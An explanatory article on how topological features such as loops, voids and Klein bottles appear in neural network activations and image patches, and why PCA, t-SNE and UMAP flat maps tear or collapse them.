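# Why flat maps of neural network activations lose loops and holes, and how topological methods try to recover them

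## What are loops and holes in an activation space?

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, one per unit, called the input's activation vector at that layer. Researchers collect these vectors from many inputs to see how a network organises information. They often start by drawing the vectors as dots on a flat map, where similar inputs should land near one another. Because the vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and the map has two, the map usually loses information. It can lose the overall shape of the data, including whether the data forms separate pieces, closes up into a ring or surrounds an empty space. Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape while ignoring stretching and bending, provides terms for these properties and some methods for detecting them without a picture.

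### From inputs to a point cloud

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied how a language model represents the days of the week in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They ran Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on the excerpts and recorded the activation vector of the final token at one layer. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so every excerpt became one point in a 4,096-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. This finite set of points is called a point cloud.

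Clouds can be much smaller than this. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses 250 prompts per condition and takes the final token's vector at five layers, giving 250 points per layer. In image networks, a point often represents one patch of a picture.

An analysis of a point cloud's shape can use only the distances between points, because the cloud contains no lines or surfaces. The researcher chooses how to measure those distances, for example by the straight-line distance between two vectors or the angle between them.

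### Why a network might contain a loop

Some quantities are cyclic. Monday follows Sunday, 1 January follows 31 December, and an edge in a picture looks the same after half a turn. If a network stored such a quantity along a straight line, some neighbouring values would sit at opposite ends. A circle has no ends, so it is the natural shape for a cyclic quantity. In the best-known case, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a circle of weekdays in two language models, which they describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

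Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, made this intuition precise. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, and assume that the network maps these values to directions in activation space continuously and one-to-one. If the set of values is closed and bounded, this mapping must preserve its separate pieces, holes and branching points. A concept whose values form a circle therefore has activations that form a loop, and one whose values form an interval has activations that form a curve with two ends. The loop may bend and stretch through many dimensions, so it may not look round.

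They compared this prediction with the 3,072-coordinate vectors that an OpenAI model outputs for short texts. The names of colours lay roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year also formed a loop. The years 1900 to 1999, which do not wrap around, formed an open curve in GPT-2, an older language model. The evidence for the loops is a three-dimensional picture, which makes the match plausible but does not establish it. For the years, they also measured the rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve, which was above 0.99.

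Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a reason why months end up on a circle. How often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. For simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts, they proved that this symmetry gives a month at angle θ on the calendar coordinates proportional to cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. The first pair traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples to it. The predicted curves also matched the vectors inside a large language model, although the proof does not directly apply to it.

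### Sparse autoencoder features

Loops sit awkwardly with a widely used tool for taking activation vectors apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ form a learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than the vector has coordinates. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the sum while keeping nearly all the weights z at zero for any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its weight measures how strongly the feature is active. For example, a feature might respond to mentions of the Eiffel Tower.

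One feature can record how much of something is present, but it takes more than one to record a position on a circle. The weights in a standard SAE cannot be negative, so two features reach only the wedge between their directions, and a full circle around the origin needs at least three. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can represent such a curve. A small group of features can span the flat subspace that contains the whole curve, with the same group active everywhere along it, or many features can tile the curve, each responding to one stretch. In practice they found a messy mix of the two, with redundant features that varied in how selective they were.

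*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports a test on artificial data built by adding together circles, spheres, other curved shapes and plain directions, so the right answer was known. A standard SAE recovered about 53 per cent of the variance of each component on average, while dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces recovered between 93 and 97 per cent. Someone who inspects SAE features one at a time is therefore likely to miss a loop. Engels and colleagues found theirs by grouping features with similar directions and looking at the vectors each group reconstructs together.

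Papers in this area often call such curved shapes "manifolds". Bhalla and colleagues admit that researchers use the word partly by convention and partly in the hope that it is accurate, because no one yet knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

### Pieces, loops and voids

Topologists describe a shape by counting its holes, and they sort holes by dimension.

A connected piece is a part of a shape in which a path can join any two points. A loop is a closed path that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape. A wedding ring has a loop, but a solid coin does not, because a path around its rim can shrink across the metal. A void is an empty region enclosed by a surface, like the inside of a football. Stretching a shape does not change any of these features. The post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of handwritten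 digits, where no amount of stretching turns a 0, which has one loop, into an 8, which has two.

The Betti numbers β0, β1 and β2 count the pieces, the independent loops and the voids.

| Shape | β0 (pieces) | β1 (loops) | β2 (voids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure eight | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface of a doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
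| Solid doughnut | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A sphere has no loops because a rubber band around a ball can always slide off. On a torus, two kinds of closed path get stuck. One goes the long way round the ring, and the other goes the short way round the tube. Every other closed path on the torus is a combination of these two, which is what "independent" means here. Filling in the torus to make a solid doughnut lets the short path shrink to a point and removes the void. A torus is the natural shape for two quantities that both wrap around, such as the time of day and the time of year.

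The exact definition, which Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, set out for readers outside topology, builds a shape from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. For each dimension k, a matrix ∂ₖ of zeros and ones records which (k−1)-dimensional parts bound each k-dimensional part. Then

βₖ = nullity(∂ₖ) − rank(∂ₖ₊₁)

with arithmetic modulo 2. The nullity counts independent closed chains, and the rank subtracts those that merely go round something solid. Take three points joined by three edges. The matrix ∂₁ has rank 2 and nullity 1, and there is no triangle to subtract, so β1 = 1. Fill in the triangle and ∂₂ has rank 1, which brings β1 down to 0.

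Betti numbers alone do not identify a shape. A circle and a solid doughnut, for example, have the same three Betti numbers. These numbers also do not reflect size. Naitzat and colleagues note that a pinprick in a sphere destroys its void but hardly changes the sphere otherwise. Different counts are useful for different questions about a network. *HOLE* (2025), a method for examining how networks separate classes of input, uses only pieces, because a loop would describe the shape of one class and not its separation from the others.

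### Why the scale matters

Strictly speaking, a point cloud has no loops. Each point is a separate piece, and every Betti number above the zeroth, which counts pieces, is zero. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (2015) treats finite point sets as topologically uninteresting in themselves. To get a shape from them, one has to thicken the points or join them up, which requires choosing a distance.

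Suppose twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the hours on a clock face. We join any two points that are at most a distance r apart, and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its corners are joined. When r is below 0.52, no points are joined, and the Betti numbers are (12, 0, 0). At 0.52, each point is joined to the next, forming a ring with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). As r grows, thin triangles form along the rim while the middle stays open. At 1.73, points four hours apart are joined and triangles such as 12–4–8 stretch across the middle, so the loop disappears.

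"The cloud has a loop" is therefore shorthand for "the cloud has a loop at these scales". *Topological data analysis and machine learning* (2022) also points out that adding or removing a single edge may change the number of holes. Persistent homology, the standard topological method for point clouds, avoids picking one r by recording the range of r over which each hole exists, here from 0.52 to 1.73.

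Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger that gives conditions under which points sampled from a smooth shape are enough to recover its holes. If every point of the shape is within ε/2 of a sample, and ε is small enough for how tightly the shape curves, then the balls of radius ε around the samples merge into a region with the same holes as the shape. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how tightly the shape curves or whether the samples cover all of it.

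The days of the week show why scale matters. Seven tight clumps of points arranged in a circle form seven separate pieces at a small scale and a ring at a larger one. Gupta and colleagues stress that the weekday ring is a curve fitted through a finite set of observed points, so the stretches between the days are interpolated.

### Projections, tearing and collapse

A projection is a function that gives each point of the cloud a position on the page, and the resulting picture is a layout. Some methods produce a formula that covers the whole activation space. Others, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, explain in their review, only work out positions for the points supplied, and have no ready rule for placing a new one. Three methods dominate the pictures in research on neural networks:

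- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies most and plots each point's coordinates along the first two. It is a linear formula, much like casting a shadow.
- t-SNE moves points around the page until those that were near neighbours in the original space are neighbours again. It pays little attention to larger distances.
- UMAP starts from a neighbour graph, which joins each point to its k nearest points, then pulls joined points together and pushes others apart. Its pull is stronger than that of t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter.

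Layouts vary a lot in how much they leave out. De Bodt and colleagues applied all three methods to 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia text, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 coordinates. The first two directions of PCA accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variance.

A layout can misplace points in two ways, and either can turn the ring of the clock face into a line. The first is tearing, where points that are close in the original space end up far apart. If the ring is cut between 12 and 1 and unrolled into a straight line, neighbouring hours stay neighbours except for 12 and 1, which go from 0.52 apart to 5.76 apart. The second is collapse, where points that are far apart in the original space end up close together. If the ring is squashed flat from top to bottom, 12 and 6 land on the same spot, although they are on opposite sides of the circle.

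Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, call the two errors tears and false neighbours. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, call them missing and false neighbours. Both errors concern pairs of points, and one misplaced point can cause both. If a layout moves the hour 12 beside 6, it tears 12 away from 11 and 1 and collapses it onto 6. *Manifold learning* (2023) cautions that collapse is a particular risk when someone picks two dimensions to get a picture, without first estimating how many the data need.

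A map can also show a hole that is not in the data, so an empty patch is only weak evidence of one. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE produced patterns that the data did not contain, yet two common quality scores were nearly the same for both layouts.

Maps of the Earth have the same faults. Heulot and colleagues give the examples of a view straight through the globe, which puts Washington beside Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, and a Mercator map, which puts Alaska far from Russia. The clock face can be drawn on a page as a ring without error, but a flat layout of the globe's whole surface must involve tearing, collapse, or both.

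## Which holes cannot be drawn on a flat map?

The clock face fits on a page but the globe does not, and better software cannot change this because it depends on the shapes themselves. A shape fits if some continuous, one-to-one function places it on the page, which means the shape is not torn and no two of its points are merged. Mathematicians call such a placement an embedding. An embedding can stretch and bend a shape enough to distort its distances badly, but it preserves every Betti number.

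### A single loop always fits

Any single loop in activation space can be drawn on a flat map, even if it is knotted, because its points can be placed in the same order around an ordinary circle. When a layout shows a ring of activations as a line or a blob, the cause is therefore the method, its settings or the sample of points, and another layout could show the ring better.

The better layout may have to be nonlinear. PCA can only project data linearly, and every linear projection of a knotted loop onto a plane crosses itself. Each crossing puts two distant parts of the loop in the same place.

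### Why a sphere must tear or collapse

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk proved in 1933 after Stanisław Ulam posed the problem, rules out an embedding of the sphere. For every continuous function f from the sphere to the plane, there is a point x with

f(x) = f(−x)

where −x is the point directly opposite x. The usual illustration uses the weather. If temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, then at any moment two places on opposite sides of the planet have the same temperature and the same pressure.

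The idea of the proof is easiest to see with temperature alone, along the equator. Suppose one place is 5 degrees warmer than the place opposite. If you walk halfway round, you reach that opposite place, which is 5 degrees colder than where you started. The difference has gone from +5 to −5, so somewhere on the way it was zero.

For the whole sphere, each point x gives an arrow on the page from f(−x) to f(x), so opposite points have reversed arrows. If no arrow had length zero, the arrow would make an odd number of half-turns as x moved halfway round the equator. It would repeat the same turning over the other half, making an odd number of full turns in all. That number could not jump as the equator slid north and shrank to the pole. But near the pole the arrow hardly moves, so the number of full turns is zero, which is not odd. Some arrow must therefore have length zero, which means that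 f sends two opposite points to the same spot on the page.

The theorem guarantees a severe collapse because the two points that the map merges are opposite each other, as far apart as a sphere allows. A continuous map therefore cannot limit its errors to small ones between near neighbours.

A point cloud is finite, so a layout can always give 2,000 points 2,000 separate positions, but the theorem still applies approximately. Suppose the points are connected into a net of small triangles that covers the sphere, and the layout puts no two corners of a triangle more than a distance h apart. Filling in the triangles on the page turns the layout into a continuous map of the whole sphere, so by the theorem, some two opposite points of the sphere land on the same spot. The samples next to those two points are then at most 2h apart on the page. The layout must therefore place either some neighbours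 far apart or two samples from opposite sides close together.

The notebook *When and How Dimensionality Reduction Fails* shows both outcomes using 2,000 points from a sphere and 2,000 from a flat disc, with each set placed in a ten-dimensional space and noise added. PCA flattens the front of the sphere onto the back, so the result looks much like the disc. Without noise, the flattened sphere would be visibly denser near its edge, because half the points of an evenly covered sphere land in the outermost quarter of the flattened area. In the notebook, variance is a better way to tell the two apart, because it spreads over three directions for the sphere and two for the disc.

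t-SNE tears the same sphere into separate pieces. Within a piece, most points keep their true neighbours, and the errors gather along the edges. The number of pieces is not a property of the data: their size changes with a setting called perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours each point takes into account. The sphere forces a tear on any layout that avoids collapse, but where t-SNE and UMAP cut depends on how they work.

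In principle, the tear can be a single point. Once that point is removed, the rest of the sphere can spread over the plane without overlapping. For example, a map centred on the South Pole can show everything except the North Pole. But places just around the North Pole still end up far apart, on opposite sides of the map.

### Why the page has no room for a void

No shape in the plane can have a void. A surface that encloses an empty region has to pass above and below it as well as around it, and the plane has only two dimensions. A closed curve in the plane encloses an area, but that counts as a loop. In general, a shape in n-dimensional space can have holes of dimension n − 1 at most.

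Computing Betti numbers from the coordinates of a flat layout can still produce a void, but the void is always an artefact of the rule used to join points. If six points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and all pairs at most 1.8 apart are joined, every point has an edge to every other point except the one opposite. Filling in the eight triangles produces a hollow octahedron, which is topologically a sphere, so β2 = 1. Ghrist's *Barcodes*, a survey of topological methods for data, shows a similar case in which the usual joining rule turns flat points with three loops into a shape with one loop and one void.

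In *CHARM*, Li (2026) accepts this limit and attaches a separate list of holes to a flat map, linking each hole to the data points around it. In Li's pictures of two intersecting spheres, PCA shows two overlapping circles, while t-SNE and UMAP obscure the circular outlines.

### A torus keeps at most one of its two loops

Let a torus have a ring of radius R and a tube of radius r. An angle θ gives the position the long way round the ring, and an angle φ gives the position the short way round the tube. The point (θ, φ) has coordinates

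((R + r cos φ) cos θ, (R + r cos φ) sin θ, r sin φ)

Dropping the third coordinate gives the view from directly above, where the torus becomes a flat ring between the radii R − r and R + r. The long loop remains as a circle around the hole in the middle. The short loop becomes a straight segment covered twice, because φ and −φ project to the same point. The Betti numbers go from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 0). From the side, the hole in the middle disappears too, leaving a filled oblong.

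Tearing the torus can avoid the overlap. A cut around the tube opens the torus into a cylinder, which lies flat as a ring. The short loop survives, but the long one is broken because the ring's inner and outer edges are the two sides of the cut. A second cut, along the cylinder, gives a rectangle with no loops.

No flat layout of a torus keeps both of its loops. In the plane, two closed curves cross an even number of times, because a curve that enters the area inside the other has to leave it again. The long and short ways round a torus cross exactly once. Flattening a torus therefore takes a cut long enough to break one of its loops, whereas a pinprick is enough for a sphere. Flattening the torus continuously, without cutting it, also fails to keep both loops. On a torus, a path that goes the long way round and then the short way can be slid into one that goes round in the opposite order.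 On a page with two holes the order matters, as it does for a string wound round two nails, so the two loops cannot survive independently.

### When several loops do not fit together

Loops can also obstruct one another without any surface. A graph of points and edges in one connected piece has

β1 = E − V + 1

where E is the number of edges and V the number of points. The complete graph K4 joins four points in every possible way. It has six edges and three loops, and it fits on the page as a triangle with a fourth point in the middle. K5 does the same with five points, giving ten edges and six loops, and every drawing of it has a crossing.

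Counting edges proves that K5 cannot be drawn on a flat page without crossings. Euler's formula states that a connected graph with V points and E edges, drawn without crossings, divides the page into F regions, including the outside, with V − E + F = 2. In a graph such as K5, every region has at least three edges along its border and every edge borders at most two regions, so 3F ≤ 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives E ≤ 3V − 6. This allows at most nine edges for five points, but K5 has ten.

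Whether a graph can be drawn flat without crossings depends on how its loops connect, not on how many it has. Even a chain of a thousand rings fits easily. By Kuratowski's theorem, a graph can be drawn this way unless it contains a copy of K5 or of K3,3, possibly with extra points along the edges. K3,3 joins each of three points to each of three others. A forced crossing also adds structure that the data lack. For example, K5 drawn with a single crossing appears to have seven loops instead of six. Researchers have used point clouds shaped like K4 and K5 to test projection methods.

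### What a third dimension repairs

In three dimensions, edges can pass over one another, so any graph can be drawn without crossings. The sphere and the torus also fit in three dimensions, and a plot that the viewer can rotate may reveal them, but some surfaces need a fourth dimension.

| Shape | Betti numbers | Fewest dimensions for an embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| K4 | (1, 3, 0) | 2 |
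| K5 | (1, 6, 0) | 3 |
| Sphere | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Torus | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Klein bottle | (1, 2, 1) | 4 |

A Klein bottle is made by gluing the ends of a tube together with one end flipped. Without the flip, the result is a torus. In three dimensions the flip forces the tube to pass through itself, because a closed surface that doesn't cross itself separates an inside from an outside and so has two sides, but a Klein bottle has only one.

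The Klein bottle has the same Betti numbers as the torus in this table because the table, like the earlier definition, uses arithmetic modulo 2, which ignores direction. Modulo 3, the torus still has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), but the Klein bottle has (1, 1, 0).

### A Klein bottle in photographs

The best-known Klein bottle in real data comes from small patches of photographs. In *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003) took 5,000 random patches of 3 × 3 pixels from each of 4,167 photographs. They kept the 1,000 patches with the most contrast from each photograph, about 4.2 million in all. They then took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness, subtracted the patch's average and divided by its contrast. This makes each patch a point on a seven-dimensional sphere in eight-dimensional space, and patches that differ only in brightness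 or contrast become the same point.

Ghrist notes that the patches seem at first to fill this sphere. Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, looked for structure in the densest regions. They measured density by the distance from a patch to its kth nearest neighbour. A large k averages over a wide area, while a small k shows finer detail. Carlsson's survey *Topology and Data* (2009) describes the steps.

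With k = 300 and the densest 30 per cent of a 50,000-patch sample, persistent homology found one lasting loop. Its patches go steadily from dark to light, and the direction of the gradient rotates around the loop. With k = 15 there were five loops, which fit a model of three circles. Two secondary circles each meet the first circle at two points but do not meet each other. These four points divide the circles into eight edges, so β1 = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5. One secondary circle runs from a left-to-right gradient through a vertical bar to the reverse gradient, then back through a bar of the opposite shade. The other does the same with horizontal bars. The resulting graph is K4 with two of its edges doubled, which can still be drawn on a page without edges crossing.

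The surface that contains the circles would not. Carlsson and colleagues modelled each patch as a polynomial in the pixel positions x and y:

c(ax + by)² + d(ax + by)

Here (a, b) is a point on a circle that sets the direction, and (c, d) is a point on another circle that sets the mix of bar and gradient. All the possible pairs of these points form a torus. Changing the signs of a, b and d together gives the same patch, and treating each pair of duplicates as a single point turns the torus into a Klein bottle.

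The Klein bottle's void appeared only after the researchers added patches to the sample. Relaxing the density threshold did not reveal it, and neither did using 10,000 patches from the densest part of the full data set. Based on the model, the researchers suspected that slanted bars were too rare in the sample, so they chose 30 random positions among the model's slanted bars and added the real patches nearest to them. The Betti numbers were then (1, 2, 1) over a wide range of scales, and a calculation modulo 3 favoured the Klein bottle over the torus. Because the researchers used the model to choose the extra patches, the result shows that the data are consistent with a Klein bottle that is thinly populated in places, which is weaker evidence than finding one without that guidance. The one-loop and five-loop results needed no added patches and held up when Carlsson varied the samples.

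Later work broadly supports these findings. *A topological analysis of high-contrast patches in natural images* (2016) used different data and found subsets with the Klein bottle's Betti numbers in patches from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, although the largest such subset shrank as the patches grew. *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs* (Sheng, 2026) describes a 2018 study that found the same three circles among the 3 × 3 grids of weights in the first layer of image networks.

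A 2020 study had proposed a related model, a torus, for patches of motion in video, but Turow and Perea (2026), in *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow*, found no range of scales at which the data had a torus's Betti numbers. They showed that the torus is only the boundary of a three-dimensional shape that the patches also occupy.

A flat picture of the photograph patches would have hidden most of this. Suppose we plot each patch of the polynomial model by how strongly it brightens from left to right and from bottom to top. The first circle appears as a ring, but each secondary circle collapses to a segment covered twice, and the rest of the Klein bottle fills in the disc. Light and dark bars at every angle land on the same point in the centre, because none of them brightens overall in any direction. The picture is therefore a filled disc, with Betti numbers (1, 0,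 0). A different flat layout could separate the bars, but both it and a rotating three-dimensional plot would have to tear the surface somewhere or collapse other patches.

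## Why do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP lose loops that would fit on the page?

Any single loop can be drawn flat on a page without tearing or collapsing, yet PCA, t-SNE and UMAP often fail to draw one. Each method positions the points to improve a numerical score, and none of these scores measures whether a loop stays closed. A loop survives when preserving it happens to improve the score, or when the points' starting positions already contain it.

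### PCA can show a loop edge-on

PCA ranks its perpendicular directions, called principal components, by how much the cloud varies along each. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the results of a method based on such a statistical criterion do not always match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r have variance r²/2 along any direction in the circle's plane. If they also vary along a perpendicular direction, independently of their place on the circle, and that variance exceeds r²/2, the perpendicular direction becomes the first principal component. The circle's plane then holds the second and third. A flat PCA map plots only the first two components, so a point at angle θ keeps its cos θ coordinate and loses its sin θ coordinate, and the two halves of the circle overlap. With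 two such extra directions, both plotted components lie outside the circle's plane, and the circle does not appear on the map.

Gupta and colleagues found this arrangement when they gave Llama-3.1-8B short sentences that each stated a clock time and a day. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days and recorded the activation vector at the name of the day. The first component mostly carried clock time, with differences between hours making up 99 per cent of its variance. The weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between days made up 96 per cent of the variance. The main clock-time direction was almost perpendicular to that plane, at 88 degrees.

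A map of the first two components would therefore have shown the ring of weekdays from the side. If the second component pointed towards Wednesday, for example, Tuesday would overlap with Thursday and Monday with Friday. Gupta and colleagues could see the ring because they plotted three components.

The order of the components depends on the inputs as well as on the network. If every sentence had mentioned the same hour, clock time would have had no variance, and the ring would probably have moved up into the first two components. Looking at more components helps, but ten components make 45 pairs to plot, and a loop that bends through many dimensions may not look like a ring in any of those plots.

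PCA projects the data onto a plane, which can bring two points closer together but cannot move them further apart. Its errors are therefore all collapses, and it never tears a loop.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE turns the distances in activation space into probabilities, does the same for the distances on the page, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities roughly match.

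For each point i, the program first gives every other point j a probability of being its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The program adjusts it until the probability is spread over about as many neighbours as the perplexity setting requires, which means a small width in dense regions and a large one in sparse regions. It then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points, so that all the probabilities together add up to 1.

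On the page, the probability for two points a distance d apart is proportional to

1 / (1 + d²)

This function is heavy-tailed, meaning it shrinks much more slowly with distance than the bell curve in the first step. De Bodt and colleagues explain that the heavy tail lets some neighbours move further apart on the page, which keeps the points from crowding together.

Finally, the program measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

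KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where qᵢⱼ is the probability on the page. Starting from some initial layout, it moves the points in small steps that reduce this number. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, write the score in a form that shows the forces at work. Apart from a constant, it equals

Σ pᵢⱼ log(1 + dᵢⱼ²) + log Σ 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²)

Minimising the first sum pulls neighbours together, while minimising the second pushes all pairs of points apart.

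Because of the logarithm in the first sum, the penalty for a tear grows slowly as the tear widens. Moving two neighbours from 1 unit apart to 10 units apart raises their penalty from 0.69 to 4.62, less than sevenfold. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, uses a bell curve for distances on the page, so its penalty grows with d² and the same move would raise it a hundredfold.

### How UMAP arranges the points

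McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced UMAP and describe it in two stages. The method first puts weights on the neighbour graph, then lays the graph out.

In the first stage, the program gives each neighbour j of a point i a weight between 0 and 1:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour has weight 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights around each point add up to log₂ k. This evens out differences in density, because a point in a sparse region gets as much total weight as one in a dense region.

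Two points can now have two different weights, a and b, one from each side, which the program combines into a + b − ab. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), which avoids category theory, treats each weight as the probability that an edge exists, so the combined weight is the probability that at least one of the two edges exists.

In the second stage, two points a distance d apart on the page get the weight v = 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ), where a and b are now settings that control how tightly points can pack. The score is the cross-entropy between the weights w of the neighbour graph and the weights v on the page, summed over all pairs:

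C = Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

The first term is large when neighbours are far apart on the page, and the second is large when non-neighbours are close together.

Computing the second term for every pair would take too long on a large data set, so the program samples. It picks an edge with probability equal to the edge's weight and pulls the two ends together. It then picks a few points at random and pushes one end of the edge away from them.

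*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that this shortcut keeps the attraction at its intended strength but makes the repulsion much weaker. The repulsion between two points that are not neighbours has weight 1 in the published formula, but about m·log₂(k)/n with sampling, where m is the number of random points per pull. For n = 1,000 points, k = 15 neighbours and m = 5, that is about 0.02.

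They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points scattered over a flat ring with some width, which needed no flattening. They used the points' original positions as the starting layout and ran the program for 10,000 rounds. The hole survived, but the band shrank almost to a line. In a second run, they changed the input weights so that the starting layout had the best possible score. UMAP still moved to a layout with a worse score, a wider ring and spurious curves. The published score is therefore only a rough guide to what the program does.

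### Why UMAP's topology does not protect loops

UMAP is known as a topological method because its theory comes from topology. McInnes and colleagues derive it from fuzzy simplicial sets, which are collections of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, each with a weight between 0 and 1. Such a collection can represent holes, but the software keeps only the points and edges. McInnes and colleagues note that including the higher-dimensional parts would capture the overall topology more accurately but would take too much computing time.

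Without filled-in triangles, a real hole in a graph looks the same as a gap that should be filled in. Suppose 1,000 points lie around a ring and each is joined to the 7 nearest on either side. The graph has 7,000 edges, so the formula β1 = E − V + 1 gives 6,001 loops. Filling in the triangles removes 6,000 of them and leaves the ring. UMAP's program never fills them in, so nothing in its data separates the ring from the other loops.

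Adding triangles to the score does not obviously help. In *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Keck, Barth and colleagues (2025) built a version of UMAP that compares triples of points instead of pairs. On standard data sets, its layouts were often remarkably similar to UMAP's. They suggest this may be due to the function both versions use on the page, or to the many triangles whose weight depends only on their longest side. Their version still scores each triangle separately, so it has no term for a hole either. Their comparison of the two methods did not test directly for loops. They checked by eye whether the layouts showed known classes and clusters, and used numerical measures, including how well local neighbourhoods survived and how closely a layout matched a PCA map.

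### A torn ring costs very little

The same ring of 1,000 points shows how little a score based on neighbours depends on a loop staying closed. Suppose a layout cuts the ring between two adjacent points. The cut separates one pair of immediate neighbours, two pairs that are two places apart, and so on up to seven pairs that are seven places apart:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28

The cut severs 28 of the 7,000 edges, or 0.4 per cent. Only the seven points on each side of the cut lose neighbours, and the other 986 keep all of theirs, but the ring's one loop is gone. In a ring of 10,000 points with the same number of neighbours each, the cut would still sever 28 edges, or 0.04 per cent of the total.

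This count is an illustration, not a measurement of either program, because real edges have unequal weights and the penalty for a cut edge depends on how far apart its ends land. The count also doesn't show that tearing the ring is the best solution. A closed ring keeps every edge short, so it may well score better, but only by a small margin.

A small margin matters because both programs move the points in small steps from their starting positions and can get stuck. In t-SNE's score, an edge of length d pulls its ends together with a strength proportional to 2d/(1 + d²). This pull is strongest at d = 1 and falls to a tenth of that by d = 20. Two torn ends far apart on the page therefore attract each other only weakly, while any points between them push them back. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) calls this limited reach "near-sightedness" and identifies it as an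 important reason UMAP and a related method depend so heavily on their starting positions.

### Why the starting positions often decide the result

In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a tiny amount of noise and ran t-SNE and UMAP at their default settings, changing only the starting layout. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both drew the circle when t-SNE started from a PCA map and UMAP started from a spectral layout called Laplacian eigenmaps.

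A spectral layout gives the points coordinates that change as slowly as possible along the edges of the neighbour graph, without letting all the points coincide. On the ring of 1,000 points, the two slowest-changing coordinates of point number j are

cos(2πj/1000) and sin(2πj/1000)

which trace a perfect circle. The ring is therefore on the page before UMAP's own score has any effect, and the later steps only have to avoid breaking it.

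*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) explains the same effect theoretically, by treating UMAP's optimisation as a local refinement of the spectral layout. This refinement largely preserves the overall arrangement but cannot create one from a random start. Experiments in other papers also support this. *ActUp* (2023) reports that neither t-SNE nor UMAP could unroll a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet curled into a spiral, once the spectral start was removed. In *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), random starts often left clusters unformed or rotated them differently on each run.

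Kobak and Linderman also found this effect in real data, using three datasets of between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. On one of them, the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the page was 0.70 for UMAP with its spectral start and 0.41 with a random one. For t-SNE, it was 0.59 with a PCA start and 0.32 with a random one. On this evidence, UMAP's better overall arrangement came from its starting positions rather than its algorithm, which biologists had previously credited.

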